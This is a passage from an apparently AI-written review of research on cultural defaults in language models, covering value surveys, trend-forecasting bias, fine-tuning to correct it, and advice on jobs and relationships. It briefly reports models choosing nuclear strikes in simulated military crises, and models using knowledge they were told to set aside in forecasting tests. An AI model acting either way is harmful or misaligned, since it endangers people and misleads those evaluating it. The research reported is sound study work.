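The conference result doesn't contradict the higher probabilities of change that Lu and colleagues found in Chinese, because a model can rate abilities as hard to improve and still expect a quarrel to end. It is better evidence about how language affects GPT's answers on education than about folk theories of change.

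### Are models Western by default?

Researchers and journalists often describe language models as Western by default. Most of the evidence comes from value surveys. A researcher asks a model, many times, the same questions that survey organizations have asked people in many countries, then finds the country whose average answers are closest to the model's.

Atari and colleagues' *Which Humans?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's models lean towards Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five of the company's models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of cultural values covering 107 countries and territories. The map's axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, according to EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a skew towards English-speaking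 Western countries.

In December 2025, Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, extended the method to Chinese models. They used a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which has 24 questions about work, family and society. They changed many of the questions to ask about "the average person", because models often refuse to describe themselves. Each model completed the survey 20 times in each language, and the researchers turned the average answers into scores on six dimensions. For long-term orientation, for instance, the formula is

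40(*m*₁₃ − *m*₁₄) + 25(*m*₁₉ − *m*₂₂) + *C*.

Here *m*₁₃ is the average answer about the importance of doing a service to a friend, *m*₁₄ about thrift, *m*₁₉ about national pride and *m*₂₂ about whether persistence brings results. Lower numbers mean greater importance, more pride or stronger agreement, so valuing thrift raises the score and national pride lowers it. *C* is a constant that sets the scale. Despite its name, long-term orientation doesn't measure what people expect to happen in the long term, and neither do the other five dimensions.

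The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on the six dimensions. Luther and Brown call a distance of 90 or less a strong alignment. The table gives the distances when the prompt named no country.

| Model | English: from US | English: from China | Chinese: from US | Chinese: from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 299 | 120 | 234 |
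| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 | 245 | 145 | 196 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 223 | 99 | 213 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 216 | 137 | 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 183 | 89 |
| GPT-4 | 192 | 128 | 185 | 228 |

In thinking style, DeepSeek's two models and GPT-5 were much closer to the United States than to China, even when tested in Chinese. This counts most clearly against model origin, one of the four routes to a cultural tendency. Luther and Brown attribute the result to the training data, but similar post-training in both countries could also produce it.

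There are substantial exceptions, though. GPT-4.1's results were close to China's when it was prompted in Chinese. GPT-4's results were closer to China's in English and closer to those of the United States in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if prompting in a language brought out the matching culture.

When a model is compared with only two countries, it is also easy to mistake the nearer one for the model's culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study, compared eight models with six countries. Five models, including Claude Opus 4, were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and the model from the French company Mistral was not close to any of the six. When the researchers told the models to answer as people from France, all eight were still closer to the United States than to France. "American"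 therefore describes the common default better than "Western" does, though it doesn't describe every model.

The distances are less exact than they look. Luther and Brown choose the constant *C* for each dimension so that the middle of the range across all their models and prompts is 50, so adding or removing a model can change the scores of all the others. The constant may be one reason GPT-4.1's distance from the United States in English was 155 in one study and 108 in the other.

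### From American values to linear expectations

Someone who knows that models give American answers to value surveys, and that American participants expect more continuity than Chinese ones, might conclude that models have linear expectations by default. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. A model's default survey answers are close to those of people in the United States.
2. The answers reflect values that the model also expresses in other situations.
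3. People with those values tend to think analytically.
4. People who think analytically tend to have linear expectations.
5. Links between values, thinking style and expectations in people also hold in models.

The survey results support the claim about default answers for several prominent models, though not for GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

It is less clear whether the answers reflect stable values. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) measured how much ChatGPT's values changed with the context of the questions. The largest change was 5.86 standard deviations, while the largest in the human studies it used for comparison was 0.53. The ratio exaggerates the difference because ChatGPT's standard deviation comes from reordering the answer options, not from differences between people. Still, if a model's values depend this much on context, its survey values may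 not apply when it answers a question about a friendship or a share price.

In people, values and thinking style are only moderately related. Among 454 Australian adults, Lux and colleagues found that more individualistic people were less holistic, with a correlation of −0.36. Holistic thinking was most strongly linked to long-term orientation, at 0.53. Squaring these correlations shows that holistic thinking shares 13% of its variation with individualism and 28% with long-term orientation, so most of the differences in thinking style were unrelated to either value.

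The link between analytic thinking and linear expectations is weaker still, at least on questionnaires, because belief in change was negatively related to the rest of holistic thinking among the Turkish adults. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the American groups expected more continuity on average, but this doesn't establish that the more analytic people within a group expect more continuity.

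Even two moderate links don't add up to a third one. Suppose values have a correlation of 0.5 with thinking style, and thinking style has a correlation of 0.5 with expectations. If values are related to expectations only through thinking style, the correlation between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. If there may be other connections, it can lie anywhere within

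0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)),

or from −0.5 to 1. So people with more American values could even expect more reversals. To rule that out, the squares of the two correlations would have to add up to more than 1. With a correlation of 0.53 between values and thinking style, the one between thinking style and expectations would have to exceed 0.85.

The argument fails most clearly when applied to models rather than people. GPT-3.5 scored high on independence, which usually goes with analytic thinking, but it also scored as holistic. GPT-4 is an even more direct counterexample. Switching it from English to Chinese moved its survey answers further from China's, increasing the distance from 128 to 228, while Lu and colleagues found that the same switch made GPT-4 more holistic and raised its estimates of change. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different versions of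 the model, but a dependable link between values and expectations should have held despite those differences.

The conclusion could still be true for another reason. English-language text might contain both American values and linear forecasts, and a model could learn each separately. Its survey answers and predictions would then be consistent with each other, but neither would explain the other. The only way to find out is to examine the predictions.

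## Whether models continue trends or expect reversals

A model's forecasts are more direct evidence of its expectations than its survey answers are. Forecasts of real numbers and events can also turn out right or wrong, unlike a guess about an imaginary couple. But neither expecting trends to continue nor expecting them to reverse is correct in general, so a model that usually continues trends isn't necessarily biased.

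A graph in Ji and colleagues' 2001 paper shows world economic growth falling from 3.2% to 2.8% to 2.0%. Whether someone predicts a further fall or a recovery depends heavily on their assumptions about how situations change.

| Assumption | Calculation | Next growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at its latest rate | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| The latest fall repeats | 2.0 − 0.8 | 1.2% |
| The fall keeps getting bigger by 0.4 | 2.0 − 1.2 | 0.8% |
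| Growth returns halfway to a mean of 3.0% | 2.0 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 2.0) | 2.5% |

The first three forecasts are all linear in some sense, yet they range from 0.8% to 2.0%. The fourth reverses the trend only because of the assumed mean. With a mean of 1.5%, the same rule would give 1.75%, and growth would keep slowing. Three points on a graph aren't enough to choose between these forecasts.

### A benchmark for over-extrapolation

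To tell whether a forecaster extrapolates too much, researchers need a series for which they know the best forecast. They usually generate one with a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is the mean plus a fixed share of the present deviation from it, plus a random shock:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + *ρ*(*x*ₜ − *μ*) + *ε*ₜ₊₁.

Here *μ* is the mean, *ρ* is the share of the deviation that persists, and *ε* is the shock. Nobody can predict the shock, so the best forecast is *μ* + *ρ*(*x*ₜ − *μ*). The forecast of 2.5% growth comes from this rule, with *μ* = 3.0 and *ρ* = 0.5. The best forecast is always the mean if *ρ* is 0, and no change if *ρ* is 1.

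A forecaster over-extrapolates by treating deviations from the mean as more persistent than they are. If the mean is 0, *ρ* is 0.2 and the latest value is 40, the best forecast is 8. Someone who predicts 24 is acting as though *ρ* were 0.6.

In this benchmark, only the latest value matters for the forecast, so it makes no difference whether the series has been rising or falling, and extending a trend is never the best strategy. When *ρ* is between 0 and 1, the best forecast moves back towards the mean but never past it. This supports predicting moderation, as Chinese participants may often be doing, but not predicting that good fortune will turn into bad, which would require a negative *ρ*.

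Extending a trend does work for other processes. If each change in growth were on average half as large as the one before, the best forecast after 3.2, 2.8 and 2.0 would be 1.6. A model that over-extrapolates in an autoregressive test could do well on such a series.

### Recent winners among shares

Early evidence that models over-extrapolate came from share returns, the percentage gains or losses over a period. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same shares' returns for the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank them.

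Both the people and the model ranked recent winners higher. The latest week's return influenced the model's rankings more than ten times as much as the previous week's return did, compared with about three times for people. But recent winners actually tended to do worse the following week. Economists have documented these short-term reversals since at least 1990. The model's training text probably included some of that research, but its rankings were more like ordinary market commentary.

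The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because they knew the companies' names and could read the news. The model had only the returns, so it's not surprising that it relied on them more. But that doesn't explain why it ranked recent winners higher, since it could have used the same returns to favor recent losers. General optimism can't explain it either, because the model had to rank some share last.

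Chen and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the numbers with price charts. They also gave GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year of monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked where the market was heading. Both models relied on recent returns, and their answers had a correlation of 0.78. Different companies trained the two models, so the similarity could come from text that both learned from.

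### Synthetic series and shares in 2026

In a later study, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested a model on series from an autoregressive process and then tried to remove its bias. They used Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They generated series with six levels of persistence, a mean of 0 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. In each round, the model received the latest 40 values and predicted the changes to the next two. The researchers then revealed the next value and asked again.

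This gives two forecasts of every value, one made two steps ahead and one made a step later. The difference between them is the revision, and the actual value minus the later forecast is the error. Gao and colleagues fitted the regression

error = *a* + *b* × revision + noise.

If *b* is −0.456, a forecast that the model has raised by 10 is too high by about 4.6 on average, other things being equal. A negative *b* therefore suggests that the model overreacts to the latest value.

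The table shows *b* for the original model, for the same model when the prompt warns against extrapolation, and for the model after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. For comparison, the last column gives *b* for a forecaster who always predicts no change, which is −(1 − *ρ*)/2.

| True persistence (*ρ*) | Original model | With a warning | After fine-tuning | Always predicting no change |
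|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 | 0 |

For the less persistent series, the original model's results are close to what always predicting no change would give. The spread of its forecasts also suggests that it expects little change. When *ρ* is 0, the best forecast is always 0, but the model's one-step forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself (20). When *ρ* is 0.6, the best forecasts would have a standard deviation of 15, but the model's was 24.9, almost the same as the series' 25. Much of the bias therefore looks like an expectation that the present state will last, rather than that a trend will continue.

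This can't be the whole explanation. When *ρ* is 1, predicting no change is correct and *b* should be 0, but the model's *b* was −0.260. The model may have extended the latest movement. Random errors in its forecasts could also be responsible, because a forecast that happens to be too high produces both an upward revision and a negative error.

The instructions may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues asked for changes rather than values, because people looking at a graph tend to start from the last point. When asked for changes, a model that simply gives small numbers will appear to predict that the present state will last. Asking for the next value might give a different result.

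The size of *b* is also a poor measure of the bias's strength. When *ρ* is 0, a forecaster who expects half of each deviation to persist gets a *b* of −0.8, while one who expects all of it to persist makes worse forecasts but gets −0.5. Gao and colleagues conclude that overreaction is strongest for the least persistent series, as it was in the human experiment they copied. That may be right, but the decline in *b* isn't enough to show it.

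### What fine-tuning changed

Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. The explicit warning helped more, especially with persistent series, but *b* stayed clearly negative at every level. Gao and colleagues therefore trained the model on about 30,000 examples from new series, using the best possible forecast as the correct answer for each.

They used a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model contains large tables of numbers, called matrices, that transform the numbers representing each token. If *W* is one of these matrices and *x* is its input, the output is normally *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

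output = *Wx* + *BAx*.

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. *B* could have 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* 8 rows and 5,000 columns, for a total of 80,000 numbers. Training adjusts only these smaller matrices. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves as before. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

After fine-tuning, *b* did not differ significantly from zero at any level of persistence. The one-step forecasts also had about the right spread, with a standard deviation of 14.8 when *ρ* was 0.6. The two-step forecasts were less successful, averaging 6 instead of 0 when *ρ* was 0, although they were less scattered than the original model's.

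Gao and colleagues then repeated the exercise with monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. They fine-tuned the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, used those from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one extra percentage point in the latest month | +0.39 points | −0.12 points | −0.05 points |
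| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning corrected the direction of the model's forecasts for shares but did not make it a good forecaster. Before fine-tuning, the model predicted that strong months would continue, and its higher forecasts tended to precede slightly lower returns. Afterwards it predicted reversals, and its forecasts were positively related to actual returns. But the predicted reversals were more than twice as large as the actual ones, which were only marginally significant. The average forecast also became far too optimistic, and the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

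Gao and colleagues suggest that the original bias came from financial journalism and other text in the training data, and that people who rated the model's answers may have reinforced it. If the text were the source, the model would have inherited the bias. However, they tested only the finished assistant, so they can't separate the text's effect from that of post-training. The prompts' failure shows that the tendency is hard to remove by instruction, but not where it came from.

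The experiment shows that a small amount of further training can switch a model from expecting trends to continue to expecting them to reverse. A developer could do this unintentionally, for instance by training a model on many financial examples from a period when prices kept reversing. The results also don't fit a simple explanation based on where a model was developed, because the original model came from a Chinese company and tended to expect trends to continue, as American companies' models had in 2024.

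### Larger models and longer horizons

Not every model over-extrapolates on this kind of task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed six models graphs of autoregressive series, 100 at each of the same six levels of persistence, and estimated the persistence implied by the models' forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, the implied persistence was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller models, forecast as if the series were more persistent than they were, much as people do.

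This makes Chen and colleagues' result look less general, because they used GPT-4o for the share rankings. But it doesn't establish that size caused the difference, because the larger and smaller models also differed in their training, and Qwen3-32B received numbers rather than graphs.

The three larger models did appear too persistent when they forecast five steps ahead. Part of this could come from how the researchers measure persistence. After five steps, a share *ρ*⁵ of the present deviation should remain, so they take the fifth root of the share that remains in the forecasts. This can make a small forecast error look like a large overestimate of persistence. If the true *ρ* is 0, a forecast that keeps 3% of the deviation implies a persistence of about 0.5, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03.

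When Bini and colleagues told the larger models that the series followed an autoregressive equation, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information had made no difference to people. Perhaps the equation drew the models' forecasts towards the latest value because it contains no other past value.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Many newer ones can write and run code, so they could estimate *ρ* from the data instead of guessing. Their forecasts would then reflect a statistical method rather than a folk theory of change. A folk theory would matter more when a question includes no series of numbers or the user wants a quick answer.

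### Runs of luck

If the outcomes of a game of chance are independent and the odds are known, past results don't help predict the next one. The opposite of the gambler's fallacy is the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a run will continue. *CogBias* (2026), which measures a range of biases in models, cites an economic theory in which both fallacies come from the mistaken belief that small samples should closely resemble the whole. A person with this belief expects tails after three heads. After a basketball player scores ten times in a row, the same person may decide that the streak is too long to be luck and that the player must be unusually good. So a model could make both errors without having two separate theories of change.

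The four largest models in Bini and colleagues' study gave the correct probability in all 100 runs of a standard question about the gambler's fallacy. This is weak evidence that they were free of the fallacy, because textbooks often discuss such questions and the models may have learned the answer.

Models seem less consistent when they have to gamble. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a poor, middle-income or rich person. The middle-income character bet about $30 after at least two wins in a row and about $25 after losses. This resembles the hot-hand fallacy, but the character may have bet more because it had more money after winning. The poor character's bets hardly changed. The model may also bet differently when it isn't playing a character.

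*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) looked at what six models wrote while playing slot machines. After a series of losses, some responses described the recent results as a hot or cold streak. When the models could choose how much to bet, four of the six wrote more about patterns they thought they could exploit. This is evidence that models can see patterns in random results, but it doesn't show that they consistently expect streaks to continue or to reverse.

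A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real pattern. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether models could identify players' strategies from records of rock-paper-scissors games. Some players chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, while others followed a rule based on earlier moves. A simple statistical method identified every strategy correctly. All seven model configurations did worse on average with the rule-following players, although the difference was not significant for GPT-5. Showing the models 1,000 rounds instead of 100 didn't help and often made them less accurate.

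In games with simple rules, when the models only had to predict the next move from the true history, GPT-5 was right 82.5% of the time and DeepSeek's reasoning model 93.3%. So even fairly recent models sometimes failed to use a dependable rule. A model that wrongly predicts that a trend will continue may have missed the rule that would have reversed it, rather than expecting trends in general to continue.

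A model can get the overall frequencies right and still make these errors. A coin that lands in long runs of heads and tails and one that alternates on every flip can both land heads half the time. In the same study, 42% of the strategies that models identified wrongly still had almost the right mix of rock, paper and scissors. A test of folk theories therefore has to examine what a model predicts after each kind of run, as well as how often it predicts each outcome.

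### Scoring forecasts of events

Most questions about the future concern events rather than series of numbers, such as whether a government will fall by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average this over many questions, and a lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

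The Beijing and Michigan students' average estimates of change, 56% and 36%, make a useful example. Suppose one forecaster says 56% for every question and another says 36%, and change happens in 30% of cases. The first forecaster's score is

0.3 × (0.56 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.56 − 0)² ≈ 0.28.

The second scores about 0.21. If change happens 60% of the time, the order reverses.

| How often change happens | Always forecasting 56% | Always forecasting 36% |
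|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The two forecasters do equally well when change happens 46% of the time, halfway between their estimates. Neither group's expectation is better in general.

A forecaster's ability to tell which situations will change matters more. Suppose change happens 30% of the time, and a third forecaster says 70% for the cases that do change and 20% for those that don't. The average estimate is 35%, almost the same as the Michigan students', but the score is 0.055 instead of 0.21. So a model's average expectation of change is a poor guide to its accuracy.

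### How models compare with human forecasters

In November 2026, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* summarized earlier research as showing that forecasting systems built on language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds, though experts still did better on rigorous benchmarks. That summary may not reflect the strongest current models. The paper also warns that researchers often test forecasting by asking a model to pretend not to know about events that happened before it was trained, and the model may use that knowledge anyway.

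A model can score well on a benchmark and still have a general bias toward predicting change or no change. If the correct answer to most of the benchmark's questions is that nothing changed, a model that favors the status quo will do well on it but badly in a more turbulent period.

Evidence on whether models lean toward continuity or change is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo. Both studies concerned choices, such as whether to keep an existing option, rather than predictions.

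There is more evidence on how models respond to new information, but it is mixed. According to *Update Slope*, an earlier study found that models changed their forecasts too little when they received new evidence. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models gave it too much weight. It also found that rumours could skew a forecast.

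These findings needn't contradict each other, since a model could fail to update on evidence that builds slowly but update too much on a dramatic headline. Small revisions also don't necessarily mean that a model updates too little. *Update Slope* points out that the starting forecast limits how far a model can move, because a forecast that starts at 90% can rise by only 10 points. A model with good starting forecasts would also need to revise them less, so it could appear to update too little.

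Optimism can look like an expectation of either continuity or change, which makes a model's predictions even harder to interpret. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared 11 pairs of models before and after post-training. Post-training reduced optimism in all five Qwen pairs and increased it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. So post-training can change how a model judges the future, and its effect differs between companies.

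*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the strongest claim that models inherit forecasting errors. It found a correlation of 0.87 between models' biases across different kinds of question and those of people who used Metaculus, a forecasting website, before ChatGPT existed. Those people couldn't have copied ChatGPT, so the paper concludes that the models absorbed biases from the same media and public discussion that had shaped human judgment.

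That explanation is plausible, but forecasters can make similar mistakes without learning from the same text. Some kinds of event are harder to predict, and two independent forecasters may both get them wrong. The comparison also covers all kinds of error, so it doesn't show that the models inherited an expectation of continuity or reversal. Nor does it show whether the same models would make different errors in Chinese, because Metaculus questions are in English.

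### Forecasts in different languages

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to give a model the same trend in two languages and compare its forecasts, or to vary the prompt language when asking for event forecasts. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, covers only English. The paper acknowledges that forecasts and the way people express uncertainty may vary between languages and cultures.

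Related experiments show that the language of a prompt can greatly affect models' answers on some topics. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) asked three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, to assess 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, using 112 languages. The balance between answers favoring Russia and those favoring Ukraine changed with the language. The answers were opinions about the war, not predictions of how it would develop.

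In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models made decisions in simulated military crises. When the two sides were evenly balanced, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. The rates in French and Portuguese were 90% and 97%, so switching away from English doesn't by itself explain the drop. GPT-5.2 launched in 100% of runs in English and 93% in Japanese. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is likely to be unusual because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the result gives little reason to expect a similar gap on topics such as rents or friendships.

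There is more evidence on the effect of a model's origin. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared forecasts for Chinese companies by an American model and a Chinese one. Slides by Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) identify the models as ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. ChatGPT's forecasts of share prices and earnings were more optimistic and less accurate. This gap seems to come from differences in the information the models had, rather than from a cultural difference in their general theories of change. It disappeared when the researchers gave the models Chinese news about the companies, and it was smaller for companies that were also listed abroad.

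A trend test would be easy to run in both Chinese and English because the numbers are the same and only the instructions need translation. A tester could give a model equal numbers of rising and falling series in each language and estimate the persistence its forecasts imply. For event forecasts, the tester would also have to supply the same background information in both languages.

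## Whether models' advice assumes that situations last or turn

Advice often depends on a forecast, even when the adviser doesn't give one. Someone who tells a friend to leave a failing relationship probably expects it to keep failing. Selling a falling share makes sense if the price will fall further, but not if it is about to recover. A person who wins some money might celebrate if they expect their luck to last, or put most of it away if they expect trouble. A language model that gives such advice could therefore pass on a folk theory of change without stating it.

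It is hard to work backwards from the advice to the forecast, though, because advice also depends on values. Suppose an adviser thinks that staying in a relationship brings a gain of *G* if it improves and a loss of *L* if it doesn't, compared with leaving. If *p* is the probability of improvement, the adviser should recommend staying when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

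If the possible gain and loss from staying are equal, staying is worthwhile when the chance of improvement is above 50%. An adviser who puts that chance at 56% will recommend staying, and one who puts it at 36% will recommend leaving. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold rises to 67% and both will recommend leaving. So advisers with different expectations can give the same advice, and those who share an expectation can disagree if they weigh the gain and loss differently.

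### Advice after a job loss

Suppose an accountant has just lost her job. She has $18,000 in savings, spends $3,000 a month and has no other income. The table shows a reply from an adviser who expects her situation to last and one from an adviser who expects it to turn.

| Kind of sentence | Linear expectation | Reversal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "You'll probably still be looking for work in a year." | "A bad spell like this usually turns. You'll probably have a good job in three months." |
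| Recommendation | "Halve your spending now and take the first reasonable offer." | "Spend about what you do now and hold out for a job you want." |
| Comfort | "Losing this job doesn't mean you were bad at it." | "Losing this job doesn't mean you were bad at it." |
| Value | "Your family's security matters more than your job title." | "Your family's security matters more than your job title." |

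The recommendations differ only because the predictions do. Her savings will last six months at her present rate of spending, which is plenty for a three-month search. To make them last a year, she has to live on $1,500 a month.

"Things will get better" is harder to classify, because it could be a prediction or something people say to anyone who is upset. Asking the model "How likely is that, and by when?" would help to tell which it is.

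A linear expectation can also lead to the hopeful reply. If the accountant had been promoted repeatedly over ten years, someone who expects long trends to continue might see the job loss as a brief interruption.

The closest evidence on this case comes from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, then replaced details such as age and income with those of simulated people. GPT-5.2 answered the prompts, and a second model converted its advice into sums of money. The researchers repeated this for every year of each simulated person's life from age 22.

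When a simulated person lost their job and their income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even when the person had enough savings to cover the gap. In the economic model that the researchers used for comparison, spending barely fell.

Someone whose income drops from $60,000 to $30,000 for one year loses $30,000. Ignoring interest, they could spread that loss over the next 30 years by spending $1,000 less a year, under 2% of their usual income. Halving their spending would make sense as a long-term plan only if their income never recovered, which is why the advice looks linear.

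But GPT-5.2 may have followed the rule of thumb that people should live within their current income. It used other rules of thumb too. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were no more than 4% of a person's assets, in line with a popular rule for retirement. The researchers also sent each year's prompt separately, so the model may not have had the person's past earnings. A more detailed prompt that mentioned planning over a whole lifetime produced steadier spending, which fits a rule of thumb somewhat better than a firm assumption that unemployment lasts. A tester could check by asking the model how long the person will be out of work.

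GPT-5.2's investment advice doesn't fit well with expecting price rises either to continue or to reverse. The model mostly advised people where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone, so shares became a larger part of their portfolios after prices rose. An adviser who expected a reversal would have suggested selling some shares after a rise, and one who expected the rise to continue might have suggested buying more. GPT-4o's tendency to rank recent winners higher in share forecasts is therefore not a safe guide to how a newer model will advise investors.

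The researchers found that GPT-5.2 recommended more diversified share funds in response to men's prompts than to women's. They added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical prompts, and traced about a third of the gap to the model and two thirds to what men and women had written. All of the prompts came from Americans, so the study does not test the effect of prompt language or nationality, but the same method could be used to do so.

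Most experiments that compare languages translate the same prompt, so they measure only how the model's advice changes with the language. Chinese and American users may also describe their problems differently. When prompts in the American study mentioned economic conditions, usually worries about inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of the person's income. A user's expectations can therefore shape the advice, whatever the model's default.

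### Careers and relationships

Career advice can also fit several forecasts at once. In July 2026 the blogger pakesmichael, in *The Missing Sentence*, gave models a dilemma in Chinese about a 28-year-old with good prospects in Shenzhen whose parents want her to come home to a stable job. The test included five runs each of Kimi K3, DeepSeek, GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning.

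All 25 replies gave much the same practical advice, to agree on a trial period of two or three years with concrete targets and to visit and call more often. A trial period makes sense whether she expects her career to keep improving, expects it to stall or doesn't know what to expect. The replies differed more on whose decision it was. None of Kimi K3's five replies described the choice as hers, while 18 of the other 20 did.

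Gemini often made a clearer prediction, warning that she would come to resent her parents if she gave in. This is a forecast of change, but it also supports the view that she should choose for herself, so it may reflect a value more than a theory of how families develop. The evidence is also weak, because the blogger used one dilemma, doesn't read Chinese and didn't run the same prompt in English.

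Naming a country may do little to change career advice. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025), which covers ten African countries, found that several models relied on general templates. For Nigeria, both Gemini and DeepSeek recommended LinkedIn, although informal contacts are central to finding work in many African economies. This is a failure of local knowledge, and it is not evidence of whether the models expected a job search to get easier.

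Two of the dilemmas in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* depend directly on whether a relationship is expected to change. In one, a user feels nothing for the partner their family has chosen, but the family says "feelings grow after commitment". In the other, a couple with young children have no warmth left between them, and both families oppose divorce.

The three models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave more individualist advice than surveys from the users' countries would suggest, by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale for the arranged match and 1.4 for the unhappy marriage. Advice against the match may rest on an assumption that the feelings will never grow, or on the view that love is a condition for marriage whatever happens later. The study scored individualism rather than predictions, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

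Across all ten dilemmas, switching from English to the language of the user's stated country, while keeping that country the same, made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more so, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. If a language brought one cultural outlook with it, the models' advice should have shifted in the same direction.

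Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, ran a larger study of relationship advice, with answer options closer to a choice between staying and leaving. They took 600 questions about work, friends, partners and family from an English-language forum. Eight models chose whether to confront the problem, disengage from the other person, or redirect, for example by seeking a compromise. The models answered in English, in each of 12 other languages, and in English while posing as a native speaker of each of those languages.

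| Recommended action | In English | In another language | In English as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Switching languages moved the models from confrontation towards redirection but hardly changed how often they recommended disengaging. If the switch had made the models more inclined to expect bad relationships to recover, they should have recommended disengaging less often. However, these are averages over 12 languages, so a rise in one could have cancelled a fall in another. Redirecting is also weak evidence of whether the models expect change, since a person might seek a compromise because they think the problem won't go away by itself.

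The language of a question can change the cultural setting of a model's advice without changing the forecasts in it. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models 20 everyday questions in six languages. After the answers were translated into English, another model could match most of them to the culture of the original language. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also of lower quality. Jain and Chopra did not measure predictions, and a vague or poor answer might contain fewer predictions just because it has less content overall.

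### Slogans and mental health

Lu, Song and Zhang tested their language effect in a practical task by asking GPT to recommend advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. MIT Sloan gives the two insurance slogans as "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT tended to recommend the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English.

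This does not test expected change, because both slogans mention the future without indicating whether it will be better or worse than the present. The model's choices may also reflect a prediction about which slogan would sell better to speakers of each language, which is sensible marketing advice. Sun and Wang dispute the study's language effects more generally. A researcher could test expected change by having the model choose between "Good times don't last. Insure them." and "You've built a good life. Keep it that way."

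Mental health advice comes closer, because whether someone needs a therapist depends partly on whether they will recover without one. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, two models read a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. On scales from 0 to 100, the models rated how depressed the friend was and how likely they were to recommend a therapist.

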